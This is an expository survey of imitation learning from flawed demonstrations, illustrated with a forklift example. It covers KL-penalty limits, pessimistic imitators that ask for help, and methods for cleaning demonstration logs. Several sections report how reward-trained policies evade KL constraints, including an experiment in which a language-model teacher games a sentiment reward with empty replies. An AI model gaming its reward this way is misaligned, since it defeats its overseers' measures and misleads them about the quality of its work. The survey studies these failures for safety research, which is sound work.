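A policy can also have a low KL divergence from the imitated policy and still produce a few extreme outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential. They proved that, for such rewards, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the imitated policy stays arbitrarily small. That policy is slightly more likely than the imitated one to produce an output whose reward is far higher than it deserves, and otherwise behaves the same.

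For example, suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance under the imitated policy, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 100 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the imitated policy is only 0.08 nats. If the output is dangerous, a divergence near zero does not show that the policy is safe.

When the reward's errors have light tails and don't depend on an output's true value, a KL penalty works as intended, and weakening it yields increasingly useful behavior. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal reward distributions in two open reward models, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are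 reassuring for those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem, and the forklift's reward is bounded because a skip can't save more than a few seconds. The skip is still a danger because it steadily raises the reward and incurs only a small KL penalty.

### Mistakes that no demonstrator made

In the cases so far, the operator made the mistake. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that reward training can produce mistaken behavior even when the operator made no mistake. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to an imitation of the demonstrator, and that imitation must give some probability to actions that the demonstrations don't rule out.

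Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of something that never happened in N trials as 1/(N + 2). After 10,000 recorded stops without a skip, an imitator using this rule would give skipping a probability of about 0.01%, so skipping would use 9.2 nats of a 10-nat budget. Removing every skip from a log of that size therefore raises the amount used only from 6.9 nats to 9.2. In a situation unlike any in the log, N is zero, so the probability is 1/2 and skipping uses 0.7 nats.

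KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a reward-trained policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the operator, while the trained policy is far from the operator. Suppose the operator never skips a stop, the imitator skips 0.1% of stops, and the trained policy behaves the same as the imitator. Imitation training reduces only the divergence of the operator from the imitator, which here is 0.001 nats. The divergence of the trained policy from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the operator is infinite, because it sometimes does what the operator never does.

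The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. Once any simple event happens for the first time, such as the truck's first day in a new building, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward from then on. That policy diverges only slightly from the imitator, no matter how safely the demonstrator behaved.

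The proof pairs each program with a twin. The twin behaves identically until the new event occurs and then switches to maximizing reward. To do so, it needs some extra code to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. If that takes b bits, the twins together hold at least a 2^(−b) share of the imitator's belief. No amount of data can reduce this share, because each twin has predicted everything so far exactly as well as its original. When the event comes, a policy can follow the twins at a one-time price of 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed has a looser 1.44.)

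Ten bits would use 6.9 nats, the same as the operator's one-in-1,000 mistake. Real planning code would be much longer, and 1,000 bits would use 693 nats. That exceeds a 10-nat budget for one shift, but if unused budget accumulates, a policy that imitates faithfully for 70 shifts will have enough. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend counting divergence over an agent's lifetime rather than per token or per decision.

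More demonstrations help very little. As they come to include more of the simple events, the simplest event not yet seen takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

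Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outcomes, so a limit of 0.1 would let a policy skip 10% of stops even if the developers compared it with a perfect copy of an operator who never skips. Any finite limit on KL divergence from that copy would forbid skipping altogether. The problem is the imperfect imitation, and Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when unsure.

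### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

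The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the teacher found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They then built a policy with a strict KL budget for the whole episode, and trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others.

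With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating program scored each of its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which the model itself continued the pattern with little further divergence, as in the shift with the careless driver. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its entire budget on switching to empty replies and succeeded only part of the time.

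Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens while keeping the total divergence budget fixed halved the average divergence per token. But empty replies stayed about as common with the 10-nat budget and became more common with the 20-nat budget.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The less optimized teacher won every comparison.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
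|---|---|---|
| Original model against 20 nats | original, 88.7% | original, 96.0% |
| Original model against 10 nats | original, 84.7% | original, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher is further from human behavior than its budget suggests. But they didn't search the training data, which may well contain blank or broken transcripts. The experiment clearly shows that a small budget can allow a lasting change in behavior, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had demonstrated that behavior.

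The researchers also acknowledge that silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple. They say that the model and its training were too weak to show the full failure, and that the theorem's idealized imitator is unrealistic. They still expect the problem to grow as real systems come to reason more carefully about what they can't rule out.

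### Replies and later work

In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that staying close to a demonstrator works only until someone wants a task done that the demonstrator couldn't do. The reader argued that winning a chess game or curing malaria deserves a high reward even if some steps are unlike anything a person would try. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this limitation, since they offer decent superhuman performance rather than the best possible.

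Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with changes that people can't see but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. That reader suggested checking whether each token and a summary of the whole text look normal. Someone replying to the post about KL divergence from a known good base similarly argued that the KL penalty keeps sentences natural, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead up to gaming its reward.

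*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a theoretical follow-up, drops the KL penalty. The agent assigns some probability to an unfamiliar course of action bringing a huge loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of event that a mentor has already triggered, so one skipped stop by the mentor would remove the protection against skipping.

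## Learners that ask the demonstrator when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced the kind of pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed as a base for reward training, under the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator hands the decision back to the demonstrator when it can't clearly tell from its log what to do.

### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

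The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy with a prior weight w. At every decision, the imitator follows four steps:

1. Multiply each model's prior weight by the probabilities it gave to the demonstrator's choices so far, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it.
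3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the list has two models of the forklift operator. The careful model skips 0.1% of stops and the hurried model skips 80%.

| | Careful model | Hurried model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99.9% | 20% | 20% |
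| Drive on | 0.1% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Ask the operator | | | 79.9% |

Suppose the careful model is the true one, both models have a prior weight of ½, and α is 0.01. Each time the operator answers "stop", the odds in favor of the careful model are multiplied by five. After three such answers the hurried model's weight is 0.8%, which is below α, so the imitator drops it and stops asking. From then on it copies the careful model, including the one skip in 1,000.

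While the imitator is still unsure, skips are slightly more common, at 0.18%. The imitator's own choices account for 0.1 percentage points of this, and the operator's choices when asked account for the other 0.08. In general, if θ is the probability of asking, the imitator takes any given action at most 1 + θ times as often as the demonstrator, provided that the true model is among those it keeps.

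An early slip can do far more damage. A "drive on" answer shifts the odds toward the hurried model by a factor of 800. If one of the first two answers is a slip, which has a chance of about 0.2%, the imitator drops the careful model, skips 80% of stops and never asks again. Setting α to 0.0001 reduces that chance to about six in a million, because two of the first four answers would have to be slips. But the imitator then needs six "stop" answers instead of three to drop the hurried model.

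If a flawless model that always stops replaces the hurried one, the lowest probability of driving on is zero, so the imitator never skips a stop by itself. It asks at 0.1% of corners, and the operator answers one question in 1,000 with "drive on", so skips occur at one corner in a million. The first such answer rules out the flawless model, and from then on the imitator skips one stop in 1,000, a thousand times as often. That answer usually takes about a million corners to occur, but if the imitator starts with a log that contains even one skip, it has the higher rate from the first corner.

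### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved three main results, all of which assume that the true model is on the list.

The first limits how often the imitator asks. If |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all decisions is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where w is the true model's prior weight. Because the sum is finite, questions must become rare, though they may never stop completely.

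According to the second result, the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the two-model example with α = 0.01, this probability is at least 98%.

The third result is that an event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts and the true model is never dropped. This requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions.

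These guarantees are extremely weak in practice. With the careful and hurried models, the expected sum of cubes is about 1.9, but the theorem's limit is 120 million. That limit doesn't constrain the number of questions until the imitator has made 120 million decisions, which would take the warehouse's 50 trucks 33 years.

The guarantee for rare events is even weaker, because the imitator's limit shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability. Let s be the limit on the sum of cubes. To keep an event's probability below q over t decisions, the theorem requires the demonstrator's own probability to be below

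q × e^(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)).

For a 1% limit over one shift of 200 corners, that is about one in 10^34,000. No real accident is that unlikely.

The imitator in the example does much better than the general proof guarantees. If it is unsure at four corners, no sequence of events becomes more than about ten (1.8⁴) times as likely as under the operator. The general guarantee is much weaker because its limit on asking holds only on average, and a rare event might coincide with an unusually long period of asking. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better rates are possible.

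The paper also includes a small simulation in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the choice, which gives 531,441 candidate models. A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities than under the demonstrator's own.

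With α = 10^−14, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Three steps in eight involve a request, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes for this run is about 2 × 10^50. The simulation shows that the method can work with few questions, but it doesn't test demonstrator mistakes, because the demonstrator always knows what the clients want. The true model is also on the list by design.

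### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier described an agent that, unlike the imitator, pursues a reward and can outperform its demonstrator, called a mentor in the paper. The agent keeps a list of world models that predict observations and rewards, and considers just enough of the most probable ones to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It chooses the plan whose lowest predicted reward across these models is highest.

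To decide whether to call the mentor, the agent draws a world model and a mentor model at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the rating of the agent's best plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan is rated zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that calls become rare over time and that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

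Their safety theorem covers any event that is simple enough for the agent's world models to recognize. If the event has never happened, the agent will never be the first to cause it, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

Here w is the prior weight of the true world model. Much as in the later proof about reward training, the proof pairs that model with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. The twin's weight divided by the true model's is c, which stays the same until the event happens because both models fit the evidence equally well. If the twin is among the models under consideration, any plan that immediately causes the event has a rating of zero.

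With c = 1/1,000 and w = ½, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.9995%. Each extra bit needed to describe the event halves c, so the agent has to be correspondingly more pessimistic.

The theorem has an exception for actions that the mentor chooses. Suppose the agent calls the operator, who drives through a blind corner without stopping, and the truck keeps earning rewards. The twin predicted zero reward, so its weight falls to zero, and the guarantee against skipping no longer holds. If the reward counts only speed, the agent may then skip every stop. An operator who skips 0.1% of stops has an even chance of skipping at least one within 693 calls at blind corners. A single skip can remove the protection, whereas one skip among 1,000 recorded stops barely changes a cloned policy.

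The guarantee still covers narrower events that haven't happened, such as driving through a crossing with someone in it, or even a second skip. Each has its own twin, but a longer description gives the twin less weight, so the same β may not be enough to include it.

The agent also doesn't have to match the mentor's action frequencies. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½. They prove that, however pessimistic the agent is, it chooses the better option more than half the time in the long run. This helps when the reward is right, but an agent rewarded for speed could exceed the operator's low skip rate.

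### Advisors who never make fatal mistakes

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the demonstrator, called the advisor, never takes an action that reduces the best reward achievable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with probability above some ε. The advisor could, for example, choose the best action only 1% of the time, as long as every mistake is recoverable.

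The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It takes an action only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

Under this check, a single skip counts as proof that skipping is safe. At first, some hypotheses may predict that the advisor never skips a stop, so the learner delegates whenever its plan involves skipping one. The first observed skip rules out those hypotheses. Under the remaining ones, skipping is safe, because the theory assumes that advisors do nothing unsafe. If one skip in 10,000 causes permanent harm, the operator doesn't meet Kosoy's condition, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

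When the advisor does meet the condition, the learner's average reward slowly approaches the best possible as the planning horizon grows. The guaranteed upper bound on the gap shrinks with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long reduces the bound tenfold.

### Matching a mentor who may be unsafe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) allow the mentor to make dangerous mistakes but measure the learner against that mentor. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it over the whole run. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's.

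Asking the mentor for help isn't enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. There is a proof that, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into more sections than the learner has questions, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

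The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, and that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The algorithm weights candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's answers and picks one to propose an action. It asks for help if the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and it also asks at random from time to time. Regret and the rate of asking then both approach zero.

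The rates depend heavily on how many features describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that makes a million decisions with two features has a regret of 0.06 and asks 250,000 questions. With ten features, its regret is 0.52 and it asks 720,000 questions.

The theory assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, so it can describe a consistent habit, which the learner will copy, but not a random slip. In practice, one mistaken "drive on" would remove a reason to ask at similar corners, since the mentor would appear to have approved driving on there. But the learner would still have to favor a policy that drives on, and one slip among many answers is unlikely to cause that.

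Low regret also doesn't make a learner safe if the mentor is unsafe. With a 0.1% skip rate and one collision per 10,000 skips, the operator has a 63% chance of causing a collision within ten million corners. A learner certain to cause one would have a regret of only 0.37. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

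*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to learners that must also earn rewards. The extended method works even when some errors are permanent and no situation repeats exactly, whereas Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number of situations. But it guarantees only that the learner approaches the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's learner can surpass a safe but mediocre advisor.

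### Stopping when the candidates disagree

Selective imitation is for learners that must imitate an expert in a new environment. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), the learner has complete recordings of the expert in the old environment, but its recordings of the same expert in the new one show only the situations, not the actions. The learner trains a main policy and a few validators, other policies that also fit the old recordings. The main policy acts until a validator disagrees, and then the learner stops or hands control to the expert. If the policies act partly at random, the learner waits until the accumulated difference between them passes a threshold.

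The theory doesn't assume the expert is optimal. In its basic version, every validator has to reproduce every recorded action, including any skipped stop. If the same situation arises again, the validators therefore all agree on the skip, and the learner repeats it without handing over to the expert.

Goel and colleagues tested a practical version with 30 demonstrations per task. They measured the share of the performance gap between the main policy and the expert that this version closed in the new environment.

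| Task | Change in the new environment | Runs handed over in the old environment | Gap closed in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

Carefully chosen validators clearly beat randomly chosen ones only in the pendulum task. The method closed 11% to 14% of the gap under milder changes to the walking robot. It closed none after a single shove at the start, because the situations that followed looked familiar. The experiments also let the expert take over at any moment without penalty, which would be optimistic for a forklift already entering a crossing.

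### Obstacles to using these methods

The imitator's list could in theory include every program that runs in linear time, which makes the method computable but far too slow to use. Cohen and Hutter likewise acknowledge that their agent is tractable only with very simple models.

A practical substitute is to train several neural networks and ask the demonstrator when they disagree. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds this rule to DAgger, using ten networks. The learner acts only if the networks' predictions are close to one another and their average is close to the expert's action. The reasoning is that experts avoid dangerous situations, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous.

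That doesn't hold for the operator's habit at the loading dock. Ten networks trained on the same log will all learn that the operator usually drives on there late in the shift, so they will agree and the learner will have no reason to call anyone. Goel and colleagues saw an extreme case in an easier version of Freeway, where the expert took the same action in every training situation. Networks trained only to copy the expert never disagreed, so the learner never handed control to the expert.

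The theorems about the imitator also don't hold if the true model isn't on the list, and Cohen and colleagues accept that in many settings it won't be. Goel and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. If the best available policy departs from the expert in a share Δ of runs, the limits on stopping and regret include a term proportional to √Δ. If no candidate can predict an operator's skips, a policy that always stops would differ from the operator in 18% of shifts. √Δ would then be about 0.42, which is large enough to make the guarantee nearly useless.

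α is also hard to choose, because it should be a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight w, which nobody knows. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true model, and if it is too small, the imitator may keep asking for far too long. When α is a fixed fraction of w, the limit on the sum of cubes grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Letting the demonstrator make every decision at first can help, because it usually raises the true model's weight.

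Fully solving these problems would still leave the operator's own mistakes in the answers. The warehouse could require two operators to agree before a truck drives through a blind corner. If each operator slips once in 1,000 answers, independently of the other, both would wrongly approve driving on only once in a million questions. But if both have the dock habit and each says "drive on" 80% of the time, they would still approve it in 64% of cases.

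## Finding and removing mistakes in human demonstrations

Asking the operator for help doesn't remove mistakes that are already in the log, so developers also try to clean the log before training. Suppose the log holds 100,000 actions, 100 of which are mistakes, and an automatic detector catches 90% of the mistakes but wrongly flags 1% of the good actions. Deleting everything it flags removes 90 mistakes and 999 good actions, and leaves 10 mistakes. Only about one flagged action in 12 is a mistake. For at least half of the flagged actions to be mistakes, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of the good actions.

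How much the deletion helps depends on the learner. A cloned policy that samples its actions would skip 0.01% of stops instead of 0.1%, so the fleet of 50 trucks would skip about one stop a day instead of ten. A greedy policy gains nothing because it already does not reproduce scattered slips. Learners that can be changed by a single example gain little, because the ten remaining skips are still enough to keep a constraint learner from inferring the rule or to give an offline learner skipping as an option. To have an even chance of removing all 100 mistakes, the detector would need a 99.3% chance of catching each one.

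### When the lost data matter more than the mistakes

Losing 1% of the good actions does little harm if the losses are spread evenly. But detectors tend to flag whatever looks unusual, and an operator's best driving in a difficult situation also looks unusual. Suppose unusual corners make up 1% of the log and all 999 false alarms fall there. The deletion then removes almost everything the log contains about those corners. If the learner skips a share g of stops there, its overall skip rate is about

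0.01% + 1% × g.

This rate is lower than the operator's 0.1% only if g is below 9%. A learner that chooses at random between stopping and driving on would skip 0.51% of stops, about five times the operator's rate.

How much data a developer can remove without making the policy worse varies by task. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) curated robomimic demonstrations from operators of varying skill. In the simple Lift task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. In the Square task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

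A person can avoid the loss by checking flagged actions before deleting them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 1,089 flagged actions would take about nine hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole log. The reviewer would keep the 999 good actions, but the ten mistakes that weren't flagged would remain in the log.

### Tracing results back to demonstrations

CUPID ranks demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy's success. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had more weight, without repeating the training. The method has four steps:

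1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it and score each test run R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure.
3. For every action in a test run and every demonstrated action, estimate how much extra weight on the demonstrated action would raise the probability of the test action.
4. Add up these effects for each demonstration, multiply by R, and average over the test runs.

A demonstration gets a high score if it made successful actions more likely and a low score if it made failures more likely. The developer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again. Agia and colleagues used 100 test runs per task in simulation and 25 on a physical robot.

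In one physical task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin into place twice as often as they picked it up and repositioned it. For the tests, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but wasn't visible. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Two methods that included a general quality score kept too many sliding demonstrations, because the more varied pick-and-place movements received lower quality scores.

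Every sliding demonstration had succeeded when the operator recorded it, and only a test under harder conditions exposed the weakness. A warehouse could run a similar test by placing a dummy pedestrian in the crossing by the loading dock and counting any collision as a failure. A policy that skips 80% of late-shift stops there would fail most of 25 such tests, which would give CUPID many failures to trace. This wouldn't work for slips, because a policy that skips one stop in 1,000 has only a 2.5% chance of skipping any of the 25. If the test score counts only delivered pallets, a shift with a skipped stop is a success, and the demonstrations that led to the skip get credit for that success.

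Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace scored test runs with a small set of trusted demonstrations, usually ten. For every action, they compute a gradient, the direction to move the network's weights to make that action more likely. If two actions have similar gradients, training on one also makes the other more likely. They score each recorded action from −1 to 1 by how similar its gradient is to the closest gradient among the trusted actions. They then average these scores over each run and keep the runs with the highest averages.

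One test of the method used robomimic's paired Can recordings, with 100 successes and 100 failures. Of the actions the method kept, 99.4% came from successful runs. A policy trained on the kept actions succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. In a physical banana-grasping task with 40 failures among 100 runs, the corresponding success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

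The researchers helped the method considerably in these tests. They knew how many runs had succeeded, and the method kept that many. In the can task, they also cut the reaching movement from the trusted runs, because successful and failed runs shared it. When the number of good runs is unknown, Lee and colleagues keep half of all runs. About 409 of the forklift log's 500 shifts contain no skip, so keeping half would discard at least 159 shifts without a skip.

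Averaging also hides a single mistake. One action in a shift of 200 can change the average score by at most 0.01, and ordinary differences between shifts could easily be larger. The trusted runs can also contain mistakes. If a supervisor picks ten ordinary shifts because all the pallets arrived, there is an 86% chance that at least one contains a skipped stop. Each recorded action is scored against its closest match in the trusted runs, so that one skip could give similar skips elsewhere in the log a nearly perfect score.

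### Smooth movement as a sign of skill

Smoothness scores don't require a trained policy or trusted examples. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) builds on research finding that skilled people move smoothly, while hesitation and tremor add rapid fluctuations. Its system, RINSE, uses two scores. Spectral arc length breaks the speed of the movement into slow and fast fluctuations, plots the strength of each on a logarithmic scale, and measures the length of the resulting curve, which is longer for jerky movement. Trajectory-envelope distance fits a simple smooth curve to the path and measures how far the path departs from it. It does this separately for the periods before and after the gripper touches an object, so that it doesn't penalize the abrupt change at contact.

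In Transport, a simulated task for two robot arms, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations, as measured by spectral arc length, succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. In a physical block-pushing task, training on the smoothest half of 200 demonstrations, as measured by envelope distance, raised the success rate from 68% to 88%. Random halves averaged 59%, so the gain came from selecting smoother demonstrations rather than from using fewer. Filtering the full Square dataset did not improve performance.

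Kulkarni and colleagues explain the gains with a formula for the disagreement between demonstrators, which no policy can remove from its squared error. If a share α of the data is clean and both groups aim for the same average action, this remaining error is

α × clean variance + (1 − α) × noisy variance.

Suppose noisy actions vary 100 times as much as clean ones. Removing the noisy actions cuts the remaining error by 97% if they make up 30% of the data, but by only 9% if they make up 0.1%. Smoothness filtering should therefore help most when much of the data is noisy.

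Smoothness is a misleading guide to the quality of the forklift demonstrations. A driver who never stops at corners avoids braking and accelerating again, so would probably look smoother than a careful driver, while an emergency stop for a pedestrian would look jerky. Kulkarni and colleagues accept that smooth demonstrations can still be poor, and assume that unsuccessful runs have already been removed. They also found that operators moved more smoothly in runs they rated as easier. A strict smoothness filter could therefore remove the examples of difficult conditions that a learner most needs.

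### Cutting out the mistake instead of the run

Deleting whole runs discards a lot of good data when mistakes are rare. The 100 skips in the forklift log fall in about 91 of its 500 shifts. Removing those shifts discards about 18,000 good decisions, even with a perfect detector. Removing only a ten-decision window containing each skip would discard at most 900.

Cutting segments has worked when the flaw had clear boundaries, as when Cowling trimmed the idle seconds from the start of each recording. It's harder when a program has to choose the segments. When Lee and colleagues selected individual actions instead of whole runs in the banana task, the resulting policies succeeded less often. In preliminary tests, this method had kept too many grasping moments and dropped much of the reaching. Lee and colleagues leave selecting segments within a run to future work.

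Kulkarni and colleagues also applied their scores to segments retrieved from earlier recordings. An existing program, STRAP, searched the recordings for short segments that resembled the task at hand. RINSE then reranked the 400 closest matches and kept 200. Average success over ten simulated tasks rose from 40.6% to 46.2% with envelope distance and to 45.0% with spectral arc length. The results varied widely by task. With envelope distance, success rose from 16% to 48% in one task but fell from 84% to 72% in another.

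Mistakes are harder to remove when a policy predicts several actions at once. If a policy learns to predict the next 32 actions, a skipped stop appears in the training targets of 32 consecutive frames. Deleting only the frame in which the skip happened leaves the mistake in the targets of the other 31.

### Letting the typical batch decide

Some methods leave the mistakes in the log and change the training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, assume that an adversary may replace a share ε of the recorded situations and actions with anything at all, as long as ε is below one half. Their robust behavior cloning trains two policies against each other:

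1. Divide the log at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) examples.
2. In each batch, compute the average log loss of the main policy minus that of a rival policy.
3. Find the batch in which this difference is the median.
4. Using that batch alone, adjust the main policy to reduce the difference and the rival to increase it.
5. Shuffle the log and repeat.

The limit on batch size ensures that at most a third of the batches contain a corrupted example, so extreme values can't move the median far. But each batch needs at least one example, so the rule works only for ε up to one third, although the theorem is stated for any ε below one half.

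With ε = 0.001, batches can have 333 examples. If the skips are scattered, about 72% of batches contain none. The median batch therefore usually has no skip, so a policy that never skips can have a low loss on that batch, even though its loss on the whole log is infinite.

The theorem concerns the total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert's uncorrupted policy. With high probability, the average squared distance over the situations the expert visits is at most a constant times

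log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where N is the number of recorded actions, and |Π| and δ mean the same as in Foster and colleagues' bound. τ is the value of the median objective at the end of training. It includes a part proportional to ε that doesn't shrink with more data. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.001 allows an average distance of about 3%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that skips far more often than the operator.

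The median can discard rare situations along with rare mistakes. Any situation that makes up less than about 0.2% of the log is missing from more than half of the 333-example batches. If two policies differ only in that situation, their losses are equal in most batches and the median difference is zero. The dock late in the shift makes up 0.125% of the log, so the objective doesn't favor any particular behavior there. This reduces the influence of the operator's bad habit, but it would equally reduce the influence of a rare correct response, such as braking for an unusual hazard. Since the algorithm keeps reshuffling, the batches it trains on will sometimes include such situations.

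Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking or running robots with 60,000 recorded actions each. They replaced up to 20% of the actions with extreme or random values. Ordinary cloning did much worse as the share of replaced actions rose, while the robust version earned nearly as much reward as cloning on clean data.

### Learning from what the demonstrator nearly did

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that people usually mean to do something close to what they actually do. For each recorded action, their method considers every action within a distance Δ. The loss has two parts:

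uncertainty among the nearby actions − log(probability of choosing a nearby action).

The policy can reduce the loss by settling firmly on any action in the neighborhood, whether or not the person demonstrated it. Because a network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, it settles on actions that fit many neighborhoods. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary behavior cloning. If Δ is too large, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than cloning.

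Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey. Each recorded two minutes of play, including missed and off-center shots. The arm hit the puck more often when trained with the new method than with ordinary cloning or two alternatives, averaged over 50 rounds of training and testing for each method. In the robomimic Can task, the new method's success rate was 21% higher than cloning's in relative terms.

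Considering nearby actions can correct small errors in how an action is carried out, but not the choice of a wrong action. Suppose stopping corresponds to a speed of 0 and driving on to a speed of 1. With Δ = 0.4, the setting in most of the experiments, the neighborhood of a skipped stop covers speeds from 0.6 to 1. Stopping lies outside it, so the loss still pushes the policy to give driving on some probability. The demonstrators in the study who most resemble the forklift operator usually acted perfectly but occasionally erred. In simulations with them, a method that favors common actions sometimes did better.

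### Repairing noisy records

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) describes a method that tries to repair flawed entries instead of deleting them. The method scores how isolated each situation is among the recorded situations, and does the same for actions. It treats the least isolated half of each as reliable and the rest as suspect, and deletes an entry only if both its situation and its action are suspect. On entries where both are reliable, it trains one diffusion model to reconstruct an action from its situation and another to do the reverse. Another network estimates how much noise a suspect situation or action contains. The method leaves those with little noise unchanged and uses the diffusion models to repair the others.

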